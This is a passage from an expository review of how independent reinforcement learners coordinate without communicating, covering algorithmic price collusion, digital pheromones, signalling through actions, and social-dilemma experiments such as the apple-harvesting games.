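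A difference in how the learners weight past rewards explains why that last finding seems to contradict spontaneous coupling, which also involves a constant ε. Douglas and colleagues' learners weight all past rewards equally, so each new reward changes their estimates less than the one before. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners use a constant learning rate, so recent rewards always count for more and the estimates keep changing. Whether coupling lasts therefore depends on both how a learner weights old rewards and how often it explores.

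Results also disagree about what happens as exploration fades to zero. Conjeaud reports that Dolgopolov (2024) and Xu and Zhao (2024) studied the very long run as the exploration rate ε vanishes, and that only joint defection remains likely in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold suggests the opposite, since a lower ε makes cooperation easier, but they let the updates shrink while holding exploration fixed. Xu and Zhao also found that simulated learners behave differently from the very-long-run prediction. The simulations seem the better guide for a market that lasts months or years.

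So far both learners have explored equally often, but Conjeaud lets the two owners choose fixed exploration rates before their memoryless Q-learners start to play. If only one learner explores, cooperation fails completely. The one that never explores settles on defection, and the other also defects except when it experiments. In the investment game with ε = 0.1, the explorer would invest in 5% of rounds and average 1.99 dollars, slightly less than under joint defection, while the other would average 2.09. If neither explores, both earn more than under joint defection. An owner who chooses not to explore therefore earns more than the competitive payoff of joint defection, whatever the other owner does. So whenever neither owner can gain by changing its rate, both earn more than they would in competition.

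An exploration rate of zero is not necessarily the best choice. In Conjeaud's simulations, a learner that explores more than its rival discovers sooner that defection is profitable, and it benefits until the rival discovers this too. Each learner's owner therefore has a reason to raise its exploration rate, and the owners end up choosing more exploration than would be best for them jointly. The extra exploration weakens collusion but does not eliminate it.

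### Fitting the wrong demand curve

Q-learners are slow, and many firms price in a simpler way. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that maximises profit on that curve, add the new sales figure to the data and repeat. A curve that leaves out competitors' prices is misspecified, and the resulting errors can raise every firm's prices.

Baek and colleagues analyse this rule for firms with linear demand. With two firms, firm 1 sells

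q₁ = a − b·p₁ + c·p₂ + noise

but it estimates a curve with only its own price in it. On average, the slope it finds is −b + c·r, where r is the covariance of the two firms' past prices divided by the variance of firm 1's. If the prices have moved independently, r is zero and the slope is right. If they have tended to rise and fall together, firm 1 loses fewer customers when it raises its price, because firm 2 has usually raised its price too. Firm 1 attributes the difference to loyal customers and charges more.

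With a = b = 1, c = 1/2 and no costs, the Nash price is 2/3 and the monopoly price is 1. If the two prices have always moved one for one, each firm estimates a demand slope of −0.5 instead of −1. Its fitted curve is q = 1 − 0.5p, and the price that maximizes profit on that curve is 1, so each firm charges the monopoly price while behaving as if it had no competitor. If r is 0.5 for both firms, they stop adjusting at a price of 0.80.

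According to Baek and colleagues, Cooper and co-authors (2015) had already shown that sellers with such curves can end up below, at or above the Nash price. Their proof constructs short price histories after which the market stays at a chosen price, so it does not show where firms would end up from an ordinary start.

Baek and colleagues start the firms with a period of independent random pricing, so r is close to zero at first. If both experiment around 0.5, each estimates the slope correctly, and its best price is 0.625. As both raise their prices towards it, both charge more than their own past average at the same time, which makes r positive. The fitted slopes flatten and prices rise again, and because they rise together, r stays positive. If the initial experiments were small and the process runs for long enough, prices climb to 1. Firms that began between 2/3 and 1 stay about where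 they began, so firms that started at lower prices can end up charging more than they do.

The result requires the firms' first adjustments to go in the same direction, which happens when they start with similar prices on the same side of the Nash price. For two firms, at least a quarter of all pairs of average starting prices meet this condition. If firms draw their starting prices from a common band, the guaranteed probability is again at least a quarter and rises with the number of firms. With c/b = 0.5, it is 37.5% for two firms and approaches 43% for many. In repeated-game theory, additional firms make collusion harder, but they do not here because no firm has to be deterred from undercutting.

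The weak point is the assumption that firms stop experimenting. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that fit the same kind of curve but keep making small random changes to their prices. If these changes do not shrink over time, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium, because each seller's independent variation eventually outweighs the common movement and r returns to zero. If the changes do shrink, the outcome varies from run to run across a range of prices.

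Within that range, near-monopoly prices depended on sellers experimenting at similar rates. When two simulated sellers reduced their experiments at the same pace, most runs ended above the Nash price. When one kept experimenting much more than the other, average prices clustered around the Nash price. Wu and Zeevi regard equal schedules as unlikely without explicit coordination, though shared default settings could also produce them. They also argue that sellers would drift towards more experimentation, because each has a reason to experiment more than its rivals. The seller that experiments most estimates its slope almost correctly and so prices well against the others, whose estimates remain distorted.

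### A no-regret learner and an optimising rival

The learners described so far could have earned more by acting differently against the same behaviour by their rivals. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines regret as how much more the learner would have earned per round, on average, by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight. In the coupled investment game with g = 1.8, always keeping the money would have earned about 0.19 dollars more per round if the other player's choices had stayed the same. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret shrinks to zero over time, whatever the environment does. Some of these algorithms raise the probability of each action in proportion to its past success. They have to randomise, because an opponent that could predict each choice could make every one turn out badly.

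Such a guarantee rules out spontaneous coupling, and proposed audits of pricing software build on it, but it does not ensure competitive prices. Baek and colleagues and *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) both cite Arunachaleswaran and co-authors (2025), who found that if one firm uses a no-regret algorithm and its rival chooses a pricing strategy that does well against that algorithm, prices end up above the Nash level. The rival needs no threats; a simple strategy that never reacts to the learner's prices can be enough.

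The linear market from the previous example illustrates why. Suppose firm 1 always charges 0.714. A no-regret learner facing that price will learn its best response, 0.679. Both prices are above the Nash price of 0.667. Firm 1 earns 0.446 instead of the 0.444 it would earn in the Nash equilibrium, and the learner earns 0.460. Firm 1 gains because it anticipates that the learner will raise its price in response, whereas a firm in a Nash equilibrium takes its rival's price as given. The increase is small, but Hartline explains that a rival can manipulate ordinary no-regret algorithms by varying its behaviour over time, and can earn more this way than by committing to any one strategy.

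A stricter guarantee, called no swap regret, prevents this manipulation. An algorithm has no swap regret if it could not have gained by replacing one of its actions with another throughout, for example by charging 4 every time it charged 5. Against such an algorithm, a rival can do no better than commit to a fixed strategy. Such a commitment can still lead to price leadership like that in the example.

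This route needs one learner and one optimiser. If both firms use learners, the outcome is often competitive. Hartline and colleagues cite Bichler and co-authors (2024), who show that a broad class of algorithms, which favour whichever action has earned the most on average so far, converges to a Nash equilibrium when competing on price. Hartline and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of algorithms, there are games in which learners with no swap regret always produce correlated play that benefits at least one of them, so not all correlation should be treated as suspect.

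### One period of memory

A learner that remembers the last round can base its action on what the other player did, so it can learn to retaliate. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners with this much memory can move from permanent defection to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov (or win-stay, lose-shift), which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise.

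Each learner now has four states, one for each combination of choices in the last round, and two estimates in each state, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The proof starts from learners that prefer to defect in every state but overestimate the value of cooperating. With g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, permanent joint defection is worth 5 and permanent joint cooperation is worth 9. Suppose the learners value cooperating at 6 after joint defection and at 8 after joint cooperation, and value defecting somewhat higher in both cases.

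At first both learners defect in every round, and their estimate for defecting after joint defection falls towards 5. Once it drops below 6, they try cooperating. But they still prefer to defect after joint cooperation, so they alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. Meanwhile, the estimate for defecting after joint cooperation falls towards 6.5. Once it drops below 8, they cooperate after joint cooperation too, and from then on they cooperate in every round. As in spontaneous coupling, they switch actions because the estimate for the action in use falls while the estimate for the untested action stays high.

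The strategy they end up with, Pavlov, does contain a threat, however. If one player defects during joint cooperation, it gains 0.2 in that round. It loses 1.6 in the next round, when both defect, and then both cooperate again. Defecting therefore lowers its discounted return if γ exceeds 0.2/1.6 = 0.125. Abreu's theory allows this kind of one-round punishment, and Pavlov is a subgame perfect equilibrium. The learners reach it without using threats, since neither departs from joint play until both do.

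The players move together because the proof assumes self-play, meaning that a single table of estimates chooses both players' actions. Bertrand and colleagues call this the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, but switched among several strategies instead of settling on one. The starting estimates must also lie in the right range. In the example, the estimate for cooperating must be between 5 and 6.5 after joint defection, and between 6.5 and 9 after joint cooperation.

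Without exploration, the learners reach Pavlov with certainty. With a little exploration and a small learning rate, they reach either Pavlov or the alternating strategy with high probability. Too much exploration prevents cooperation. In simulations, no run ended in cooperation when learners took their lower-rated action a fifth of the time. A neural network trained first against a random opponent and then against itself also reached Pavlov, after about 6,000 training steps. This suggests the result does not depend on storing the estimates in a table.

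### Would firms keep such algorithms?

The routes differ in what links the agents' choices, and so in what breaks the link.

| Route | What links the agents' choices | What it needs | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spontaneous coupling** | Learners switch actions almost together | Rare exploration, updates only for the action taken | Frequent exploration, counterfactual updating |
| **Deterministic bandits** | Same algorithm and same history | Rewards with little or no noise | Continued independent randomness |
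| **Wrong demand curves** | Prices rise or fall together | Similar starting prices, little later experimentation | Continued independent experiments, data on rivals' prices |
| **No-regret learner and optimiser** | The learner adapts to its rival's strategy | A rival that anticipates this | For many algorithms, a second learner in place of the optimiser |
| **One period of memory** | A shared table, then retaliation | High starting estimates, some patience | Frequent exploration |

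Independent randomness works against most of these routes, but it is costly for the firm that uses it. Douglas and colleagues note that bandit algorithms that never stop experimenting, and so never collude in the long run, also perform worse for a single firm in a stable market. A firm that chose its software by testing it in isolation would therefore tend to pick an algorithm that can collude.

Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard programs that keep prices high by mistake. This is less certain for spontaneous coupling. If the owner of one coupled learner replaces it with a program that always defects, cooperating earns the other learner only 1.8 dollars a round, and it soon starts to defect as well. The owner's income then falls from about 3.5 dollars a round to little more than 2. A firm that tried such a replacement could therefore conclude that the original, "mistaken" program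 was better. Conjeaud compares the other learner's response to tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because it leaves room for cooperation but does not let the other side exploit it for long.

Sellers can more easily give up a wrong demand curve. Wu and Zeevi let each seller choose whether to include its rivals' prices in its demand model. Sellers that include them earn more than those that don't, whatever the others choose, and when all sellers include them, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium. Conjeaud reaches a different conclusion because the owners in that model can change only how much their programs explore, while Wu and Zeevi's sellers can change what their programs observe. Sellers that include rivals' past prices use them to estimate demand and to forecast rivals' next prices. However, a program that sees those prices and has some memory could also learn to retaliate.

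## Coordination through a shared world and overlapping rewards

Learners without memory can affect each other only through their rewards. But in most environments, agents also change a state that others can see. An ant leaves a scent, a robot blocks a tunnel, and a firm posts a price. Other agents can learn to respond to these changes. Whether they have a reason to coordinate depends on their rewards, especially on how much each agent's reward counts benefits to the others.

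### Trails and digital pheromones

The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the idea of stigmergy in the 1950s while studying social insects. Building a termite nest takes a whole colony, usually over several generations, although no single termite knows the overall goal. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, describe stigmergy as a loop with four parts: a medium, a trace, a condition and an action. An insect leaves a trace in the medium, such as the soil of the nest. When another insect meets the trace under the right condition, it takes an action that changes the medium again.

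Ant trails show how such a loop can find a good solution. Ants deposit a scent, or pheromone, as they walk between food and the nest, and they tend to follow the stronger of two trails. Suppose equal numbers of ants start out on two routes, one of which takes 10 minutes there and back and the other 20. Each ant on the short route makes twice as many trips an hour, so that route receives twice as many deposits. More ants then choose it and strengthen it further. The pheromone also evaporates, which removes trails to food that has run out.

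Engineers have copied this mechanism with digital pheromones, which are numbers stored for each location on a map. In ant colony optimisation, a search method, the simulated ants follow a fixed rule and only the trails change. Reinforcement learners can also learn how to respond to the trails.

Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, gave such a map to simulated robots that fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel. The trace of recent activity in each cell follows the rule

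ρ ← (1 − d) · ρ + b

where ρ is the strength of the trace, d the share that evaporates at each step, and b the amount that new activity adds. If a robot stays in a cell, the trace approaches b/d, the level at which deposits and evaporation balance. Once the robot leaves, nothing more is added and the trace fades. With d = 0.1 it halves in six or seven steps, so its strength shows roughly how recently a robot was there. The map also records what the robot was doing and whether it was carrying a pellet. Each robot sees only the entries for the cells around it.

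| Pellets delivered per episode | 1 robot | 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent deep Q-learners** | 43 | 63 | 73 | 43 | 35 |
| **MAPPO, a method with centralised training** | 43 | 99 | 57 | 22 | 2 |
| **Pheromones and gradual training** | 46 | 87 | 115 | 105 | 110 |

Deep Q-learners use a neural network instead of a table to store their estimates. The robots in the bottom row had pheromones, but they also trained differently. Two learned first, and each later robot learned while the earlier robots' policies stayed frozen. The results therefore don't separate the effect of the pheromones from the effect of the training.

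In Aina and Ha's tests, teams of four robots without pheromones often jammed in the tunnel, even when they shared their rewards. With pheromones, four robots learned to space themselves out and give way to each other, but five could still get stuck. Adding gradual training solved this, and two of the five robots learned to stay idle while the others worked. They lost little reward by idling because all the robots shared the reward for each pellet. Eight robots delivered no more pellets than four robots did, so the method prevented jams but did not make use of the extra robots.

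Digital pheromones are a borderline case of coordination without messages. In Aina and Ha's system, the software writes to the map automatically, so the robots don't choose what to record. Real robots would need something like shared servers, projected codes or radio tags to reproduce this. Xu and colleagues' system adds explicit communication, because neighbouring agents compare priority values over a dedicated channel to decide which of them may act.

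### How much a trace can convey

An observer that can distinguish K values of the state gets at most log₂ K bits of information from seeing it once. A cell that is either marked or unmarked conveys at most 1 bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and a price from a list of 15 conveys at most 3.9 bits. An agent reaches this limit only if it fully controls the value and uses all K values equally often.

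Using the state in this way can be expensive, because the action that sends the right signal is not always the one that earns the most. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, worked out the trade-off for an agent whose observer sees the states of the environment but not the agent's actions. They treat the environment as a communication channel, with the action as its input and the next state as its output. The highest rate at which the agent can send messages reliably is

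C = max I(X; S⁺ | S)

where S is the current state, X the action and S⁺ the next state. The quantity I(X; S⁺ | S), called conditional mutual information, is the number of bits that the next state reveals about the action to an observer who already knows the current state. The maximum runs over policies that choose at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Wu and colleagues proved that policies which also use the earlier history cannot achieve a higher rate.

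To see how much reward an agent sacrifices by signaling, suppose it has two actions that lead to visibly different states, and one earns 1 per step while the other earns nothing. If the agent always takes the better action, it conveys nothing, because the observer can predict every step. If it takes the worse action 5% of the time, it gives up 5% of its reward and can convey up to 0.29 bits per step. Conveying half a bit per step means giving up 11% of the reward, and a full bit means giving up 50%. Wu and colleagues proved that, in general, each additional bit requires sacrificing at least as much reward as the one before.

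They also trained neural networks to send messages through actions. In a ball-catching game with 27 states and three actions, the average reward without any messages was 1.66. When sending 0.2 bits per step, the networks earned 1.5 with no errors, or 1.6 with one wrong bit in 10,000. When the environment responded less predictably to the actions, the networks could send fewer bits at the same reliability.

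Since one network learned to encode messages and another to decode them, this is explicit communication through actions. The calculation still gives an upper limit for tacit signals, which must pass through the same channel. An agent can send some of those signals without giving up any reward, because when its best action depends on something only it has seen, taking that action reveals the information. For example, a pursuer that suddenly turns shows its teammates that the prey may have turned.

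### Signalling by position

Grupen and colleagues measured how much pursuers gain from watching each other. Their evader tries to escape through the widest gap between pursuers, so a slower team has to close the gaps together. Three pursuers learned independently, each earning 50 for a capture and losing 0.1 at every other step. Untrained pursuers almost never catch a faster evader, so the pursuers began training 20% faster than the evader and heading straight for it, then were gradually slowed. Pursuers that lacked either the early speed advantage or the initial straight-line chase did not learn to catch the evader.

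The trained team could catch the evader while moving at half the evader's speed. Pursuers that always ran straight at the evader failed once they had no speed advantage. A team that followed a hand-written rule for encircling the evader failed at about 80% of the evader's speed, as did a team that had the same training as the successful one but whose members could not see each other.

The pursuers that could not see each other still learned to coordinate by each taking a fixed role, such as always approaching from the left, so they did not need to exchange information during the chase. They failed at lower speeds, which suggests that the successful team did better because its members adjusted to each other's movements.

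Grupen and colleagues also calculated how much one pursuer's action revealed about a teammate's next action. The successful team averaged up to 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other teams. This measure can overstate how much information teammates exchange, because pursuers chasing the same evader may move in related ways even if they ignore each other. For example, the pursuers that ran straight at the evader ignored their teammates, but their score still rose slightly at low speeds.

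### Crowding on a grid

Adding agents makes the shared state harder to learn from, because more policies are changing at once. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) places Q-learners on a square grid with 8 to 32 cells per side, where they fill between 3% and 50% of the cells. Each agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a single goal and loses 0.005 per step. A test episode succeeds only if every agent reaches the goal.

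Yamaguchi found three regimes. On small, sparsely filled grids, success was high and the learners' prediction errors were stable. On crowded or large grids, the agents jammed and the success rate fell to almost zero. In a fragile regime between these, the agents repeatedly learned to arrive close together and then lost the ability. This happened with 18 agents on a 24 by 24 grid, for example, whereas 16 agents on a 16 by 16 grid improved steadily.

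The boundaries between the regimes are less precise than this description suggests. Yamaguchi set the thresholds for success and stability at the 60th percentiles of the results. Training episodes also ended once the agents had collected 80% of the possible reward. If test episodes ended the same way, a large group would often fail because the episode ended before its last members arrived, even without a jam.

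The agents were also not fully independent, because they shared one neural network and one store of past experience. Only an identity label in the input allowed them to behave differently. When Yamaguchi removed the labels, the three regimes disappeared and success no longer varied with crowding. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause each agent's environment to drift, and that this drift produces the regimes. But a shared policy still changes as it learns, so some drift should remain without the labels. The test shows more clearly that the regimes depend on agents being able to take different roles.

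### Help that leaves no trace

An agent also can't always tell from the state what another agent has done. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a task with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key on the floor cannot tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it.

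Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, including one whose agents could communicate. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Some of the trained agents learned to open their own doors but then kept the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

Telling each agent its own previous action did help, but only with the simplest algorithm, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Even then, success varied widely between runs. Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation by adding a correction term to the learning rule, derived from how one agent's reward depends on the other agent's learning.

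The problem therefore seems to have been at least partly on the giver's side. Letting an agent observe its own last action did not make the partner's gift any easier to see, but it did let the agent connect dropping the key with the later reward. Working out which earlier action earned a reward is called credit assignment, and it is harder here because dropping the key earns nothing until the partner has also learned to use it.

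### How much overlap makes cooperation worthwhile

Agents need a reason to coordinate as well as the information to do it. In a social dilemma, one possible reason is reward overlap. If each of two agents has a reward that puts weight 1 − w on its own payoff and w on the other's, the agents are selfish at w = 0 and have the same goal at w = 1/2.

In the investment game, investing costs a player 2 − g and gives the other player g, so it changes the player's combined reward by

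−(1 − w)(2 − g) + w · g = 2w − (2 − g)

which is positive if

w > (2 − g)/2

The threshold is 0.1 for g = 1.8 and 0.4 for g = 1.2. It is higher for g = 1.2 because investing costs the player more and helps the other less. The threshold does not depend on the other player's choice, so above it, investing is better whatever the other does. Cooperation then requires no memory, patience or threat of retaliation. Counterfactual updating, which teaches selfish learners to keep their money, would teach learners above the threshold to invest.

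Some researchers instead keep the agent's own payoff at full weight and add w times the other agent's. The threshold for w is then (2 − g)/g, which is 0.11 and 0.67 in the two examples. Weights from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use the same idea to measure how difficult a dilemma is. They calculate the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains the better choice. In the investment game this share is g/2, or 90% for g = 1.8 and 60% for g = 1.2.

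Larger groups often need more overlap. If n players split the pool and each passes a share w of its reward to the others equally, a player does better by investing when w exceeds 1 − g/n. With g = 1.8, this threshold rises from 10% for two players to 55% for four and 74% for seven, because each investor gets back a smaller part of what it puts in. But Willis and colleagues found that this depends on how the players affect one another. In some games, the required overlap doesn't have to grow with group size if players can choose who receives the rewards they pass on.

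They propose that agents commit to these payments in advance by contract. The resulting coordination is no longer tacit, because it rests on an agreement. Coordination can still be tacit when the overlap in rewards comes from the environment or from a single owner who sets every agent's rewards.

### When everyone receives the same reward

A fully shared reward removes the social dilemma, because anything that benefits the team benefits each agent. Learning can still fail because the reward does not show which agent's actions produced it. Suppose each of n agents adds an independent, equally variable amount to the team's reward. The reward's variance is then n times that of one agent's contribution, so an agent needs about n times as many trials to measure the effect of its actions as precisely as it could alone. An agent may also become what researchers call a lazy agent, which learns to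 do nothing because it receives the reward whenever its teammates succeed.

Centralised training can help in principle. Value-decomposition methods such as QMIX split an estimate of the team's value into a part for each agent. COMA compares the value of the action an agent took with what the team could have expected if that agent had acted differently, much as counterfactual updating does for a single learner.

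These methods do not always solve the problem. In the hidden-gift task, QMIX and two related methods did worse than the simplest independent learners. Their agents stopped dropping the key and eventually failed to open even their own doors. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the shared updates drowned out the reward of an agent that had opened its door. In the tunnel experiment, Aina and Ha trained a deep Q-learner that learned from the robots' joint actions. It delivered no pellets with seven or eight robots, while independent learners still delivered about 30.

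### Hunting, gathering and harvesting

Agents with separate rewards have to learn whether to cooperate and how to do it at the same time. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced games to study the two together. Cooperating in these games takes a whole policy, such as hunting with a partner, rather than a single action.

To identify a dilemma in such a game, they train some agents under conditions that encourage cooperation and others under conditions that encourage defection. They then pair the resulting policies and record four average payoffs: R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if T > R, P > S or both. An agent may defect out of greed if T > R and out of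 fear if P > S. Both motives apply in the investment game.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent for a while, which leaves the apples to its rival. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and mostly left each other alone when they were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and their rewards overlap because when one makes a capture, the other is also rewarded if it is nearby. The wolves hunted together more when the reward was shared over a larger area or when the bonus for a joint capture was greater. Some met first and then searched for prey, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

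Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a payoff table cannot show this difference in difficulty.

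Agents with a higher discount factor defected more in both games. In Gathering, patience can encourage defection because firing at a rival brings no immediate reward, only a later one when the apples are uncontested. Patience favours whichever behaviour has delayed benefits, so it does not always support cooperation as it does in repeated-game theory.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to a resource that agents can exhaust. The resource is apples, which grow back faster when more of them remain nearby.

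| Apples remaining nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | Never regrows |
| **1 or 2** | 1% | 100 steps |
| **3 or 4** | 5% | 20 steps |
| **5 or more** | 10% | 10 steps |

An agent that takes an apple gets the whole benefit but bears only part of the loss from slower growth. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably because it bore the whole loss, but a group of selfish deep Q-learners did not. For about 900 episodes they harvested inefficiently and the apples survived. As they improved, they began to strip the trees, until they collected less than half as much per episode as when they moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

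The recovery came from conflict rather than restraint. Agents could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, and they learned to use it more and more. This left fewer agents harvesting at any time, so the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the harvest was much less sustainable. In another experiment, they allowed only one of twelve agents to use it. That agent drove the others out of a small territory and harvested it sustainably, while the rest exhausted most of the map. The harvest was less equal on maps where walls made territories easier to defend. A healthy stock therefore does not prove that agents have learned to cooperate, because conflict and exclusion can also preserve it.

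Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of group size and reward overlap more directly in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained agents on a newer version of the apple game, starting with one agent and gradually adding the others. Groups of two to four maintained the apples in all five training runs, but groups of five or more ate them all. In a larger group, the harm from overharvesting is spread over more agents, so each has more to gain by overharvesting.

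Willis and colleagues then started with selfish agents and increased the reward overlap step by step. In one game with seven agents, the group's total reward averaged 208 when each agent kept 46% of its own reward and passed on the rest, and 540 when each kept 29%. Sharing more than that did not raise the total further. An agent that keeps 29% still gives its own reward two and a half times the weight of any other agent's, so the group did not need a fully common goal.

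A shared reward can also depend on the state instead of on what the other agents earn. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) ranked 500 episodes of random play by how well the group withstood a sudden loss of apples. They used these rankings to learn a reward based on features such as the number of apples left and the agents' distance from them. Some versions made the agents so cautious that they preserved the apples but ate few. The best version combined the shared reward with a reward for each agent's own consumption. Two agents trained with it ate the last apple in only 13.2% of test episodes.

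The same approach helped in a larger environment with four agents. Agents trained with the combined reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents rewarded only for their own consumption. They also harvested more, averaging 22.9 apples instead of 16.7. This version relied on features the researchers chose by hand, and the agents could see the whole environment. Agents with a narrower view, or in a less familiar environment, might do worse.

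### Effects on outsiders

Experiments on social dilemmas usually measure success by adding up the agents' rewards, which leaves out effects on anyone else. Overlapping rewards lead each agent to consider its effect on the other agents, and outsiders also benefit if the same actions help them. Willis and colleagues mention farmers who routinely give antibiotics to their animals, which is profitable for each farmer but increases antibiotic resistance. If farmers shared their profits, each would take into account some of the harm that resistance does to other farms and use fewer antibiotics, which would also benefit hospital patients.

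In a pricing market, overlap has the opposite effect on outsiders. A firm that raises its price sends some customers to its rival, which helps the rival but hurts the customers. In the logit market, suppose each firm puts weight 1 − w on its own profit and w on its rival's, for example because they have some of the same shareholders. If each firm then chooses its best price given the other's, both charge

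p = c + μ / [ 1 − q/(1 − w) ]

where q is each firm's sales at that price.

| Weight on the rival's profit | Price | Customers who buy neither product |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.473 | 6% |
| **0.1** | 1.518 | 7% |
| **0.2** | 1.583 | 9% |
| **0.4** | 1.792 | 18% |
| **0.5** | 1.925 | 27% |

The investment game has a threshold because each player has only two choices. Firms can adjust their prices by small amounts, so even a little overlap in their rewards raises prices. At w = 0.5, both firms maximise their joint profit and charge the monopoly price, although neither retaliates or threatens to. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, the firms together gain 0.229 per period and their customers lose the equivalent of 0.388.

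## Simulated markets run by learning algorithms

Most competing firms have no stake in each other's profits, so coordination between their pricing programs has to come from learning. Theory shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens or how far prices rise. Researchers therefore simulate markets and measure the prices.

### The Calvano experiment

Calvano and colleagues ran the two-firm logit market with 15 prices, one period of memory, a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. Each learner's starting estimates were based on a rival that priced at random. Exploration faded slowly enough for random play alone to update each of the 3,375 entries in a learner's table about 20 times.

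The simulation ran 1,000 times. A run ended once each firm's preferred price in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs reached this point, after 400,000 to several million periods depending on how quickly exploration decreased.

The profit index averaged 0.85, so each firm earned about 44% more than in the Nash equilibrium. Prices were almost always above the Nash price but rarely as high as the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues also tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90.

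Although the two learners started out identical, they settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In 37% they charged different constant prices, and in the rest their prices cycled, usually between two values. Profits were lowest in the longer cycles, where the profit index was 0.79. In half of all sessions, each firm's policy was a best response to the other's at the prices they actually charged. On average, a firm could have earned only 0.2% more by switching to its best response.

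### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained firm to cut its price for a single period, after which both firms followed their learned policies again. When the firms had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. After a small cut, the first firm lowered its price further, so both prices fell below the level of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

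The rival's price stayed above the Nash price of 1.473, but the rival's response still made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The firm that cut its price typically lost 3–4% of its discounted profits. Calvano and colleagues interpret the drop and return as punishment, but other researchers dispute this. In 92% of sessions, prices also returned to their long-run level from every possible pair of starting prices.

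### More firms, less patience, unequal costs

The profit index fell when Calvano and colleagues made the market less favourable to collusion, though by very different amounts.

| Change to the market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.85 |
| **Three firms** | 0.64 |
| **Four firms** | 0.56 |
| **Discount factor of 0.35** | 0.16 |
| **One firm's cost halved** | 0.76 |
| **Small random changes in demand** | 0.80 |
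| **Larger random changes in demand** | 0.70 |
| **A firm that enters and leaves at random** | Below 0.60 |

The lower profits with four firms are more likely due to incomplete learning than to a weaker incentive to collude. In repeated-game theory, four firms need a discount factor of only 0.56 to sustain the monopoly price, and theirs is 0.95. But a fourth firm enlarges each learner's table to more than 750,000 entries, so if exploration fades at the same speed, the learner updates each entry far less often. When Calvano and colleagues gave three firms more time to explore, the firms' profit index rose from 0.64 to about 0.75.

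Impatience also reduced profits more than theory requires. At a discount factor of 0.35, two rational firms could still sustain a price of 1.775, an index of 0.87, but the learners reached only 0.16, barely above the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce. Learners without memory also did little better than 0.12, unlike the memoryless learners that cooperate through spontaneous coupling.

When costs were unequal, the learners split the gains in favour of the less efficient firm. To maximise joint profit, that firm would have to sell less so that its lower-cost rival could sell more, and it might then earn less than under competition. Since the firms cannot pay each other compensation, they settle for a lower joint profit.

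### How long learning takes

A million periods is a long time in most markets, about 114 years if prices change every hour. Dorner cites the economist Ulrich Schwalbe, who concluded in 2018 that algorithmic collusion was much harder to achieve than legal scholars often assumed. Dorner adds that researchers can use simple algorithms in simple simulated markets, which avoids many problems that arise in machine learning elsewhere.

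Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the learners settle, and that firms could train their software in advance. But training helps less if the software later meets a different rival. When the researchers paired trained learners with new partners, profits fell sharply at first, but the new pairs learned to raise prices again in less than a tenth of the original time.

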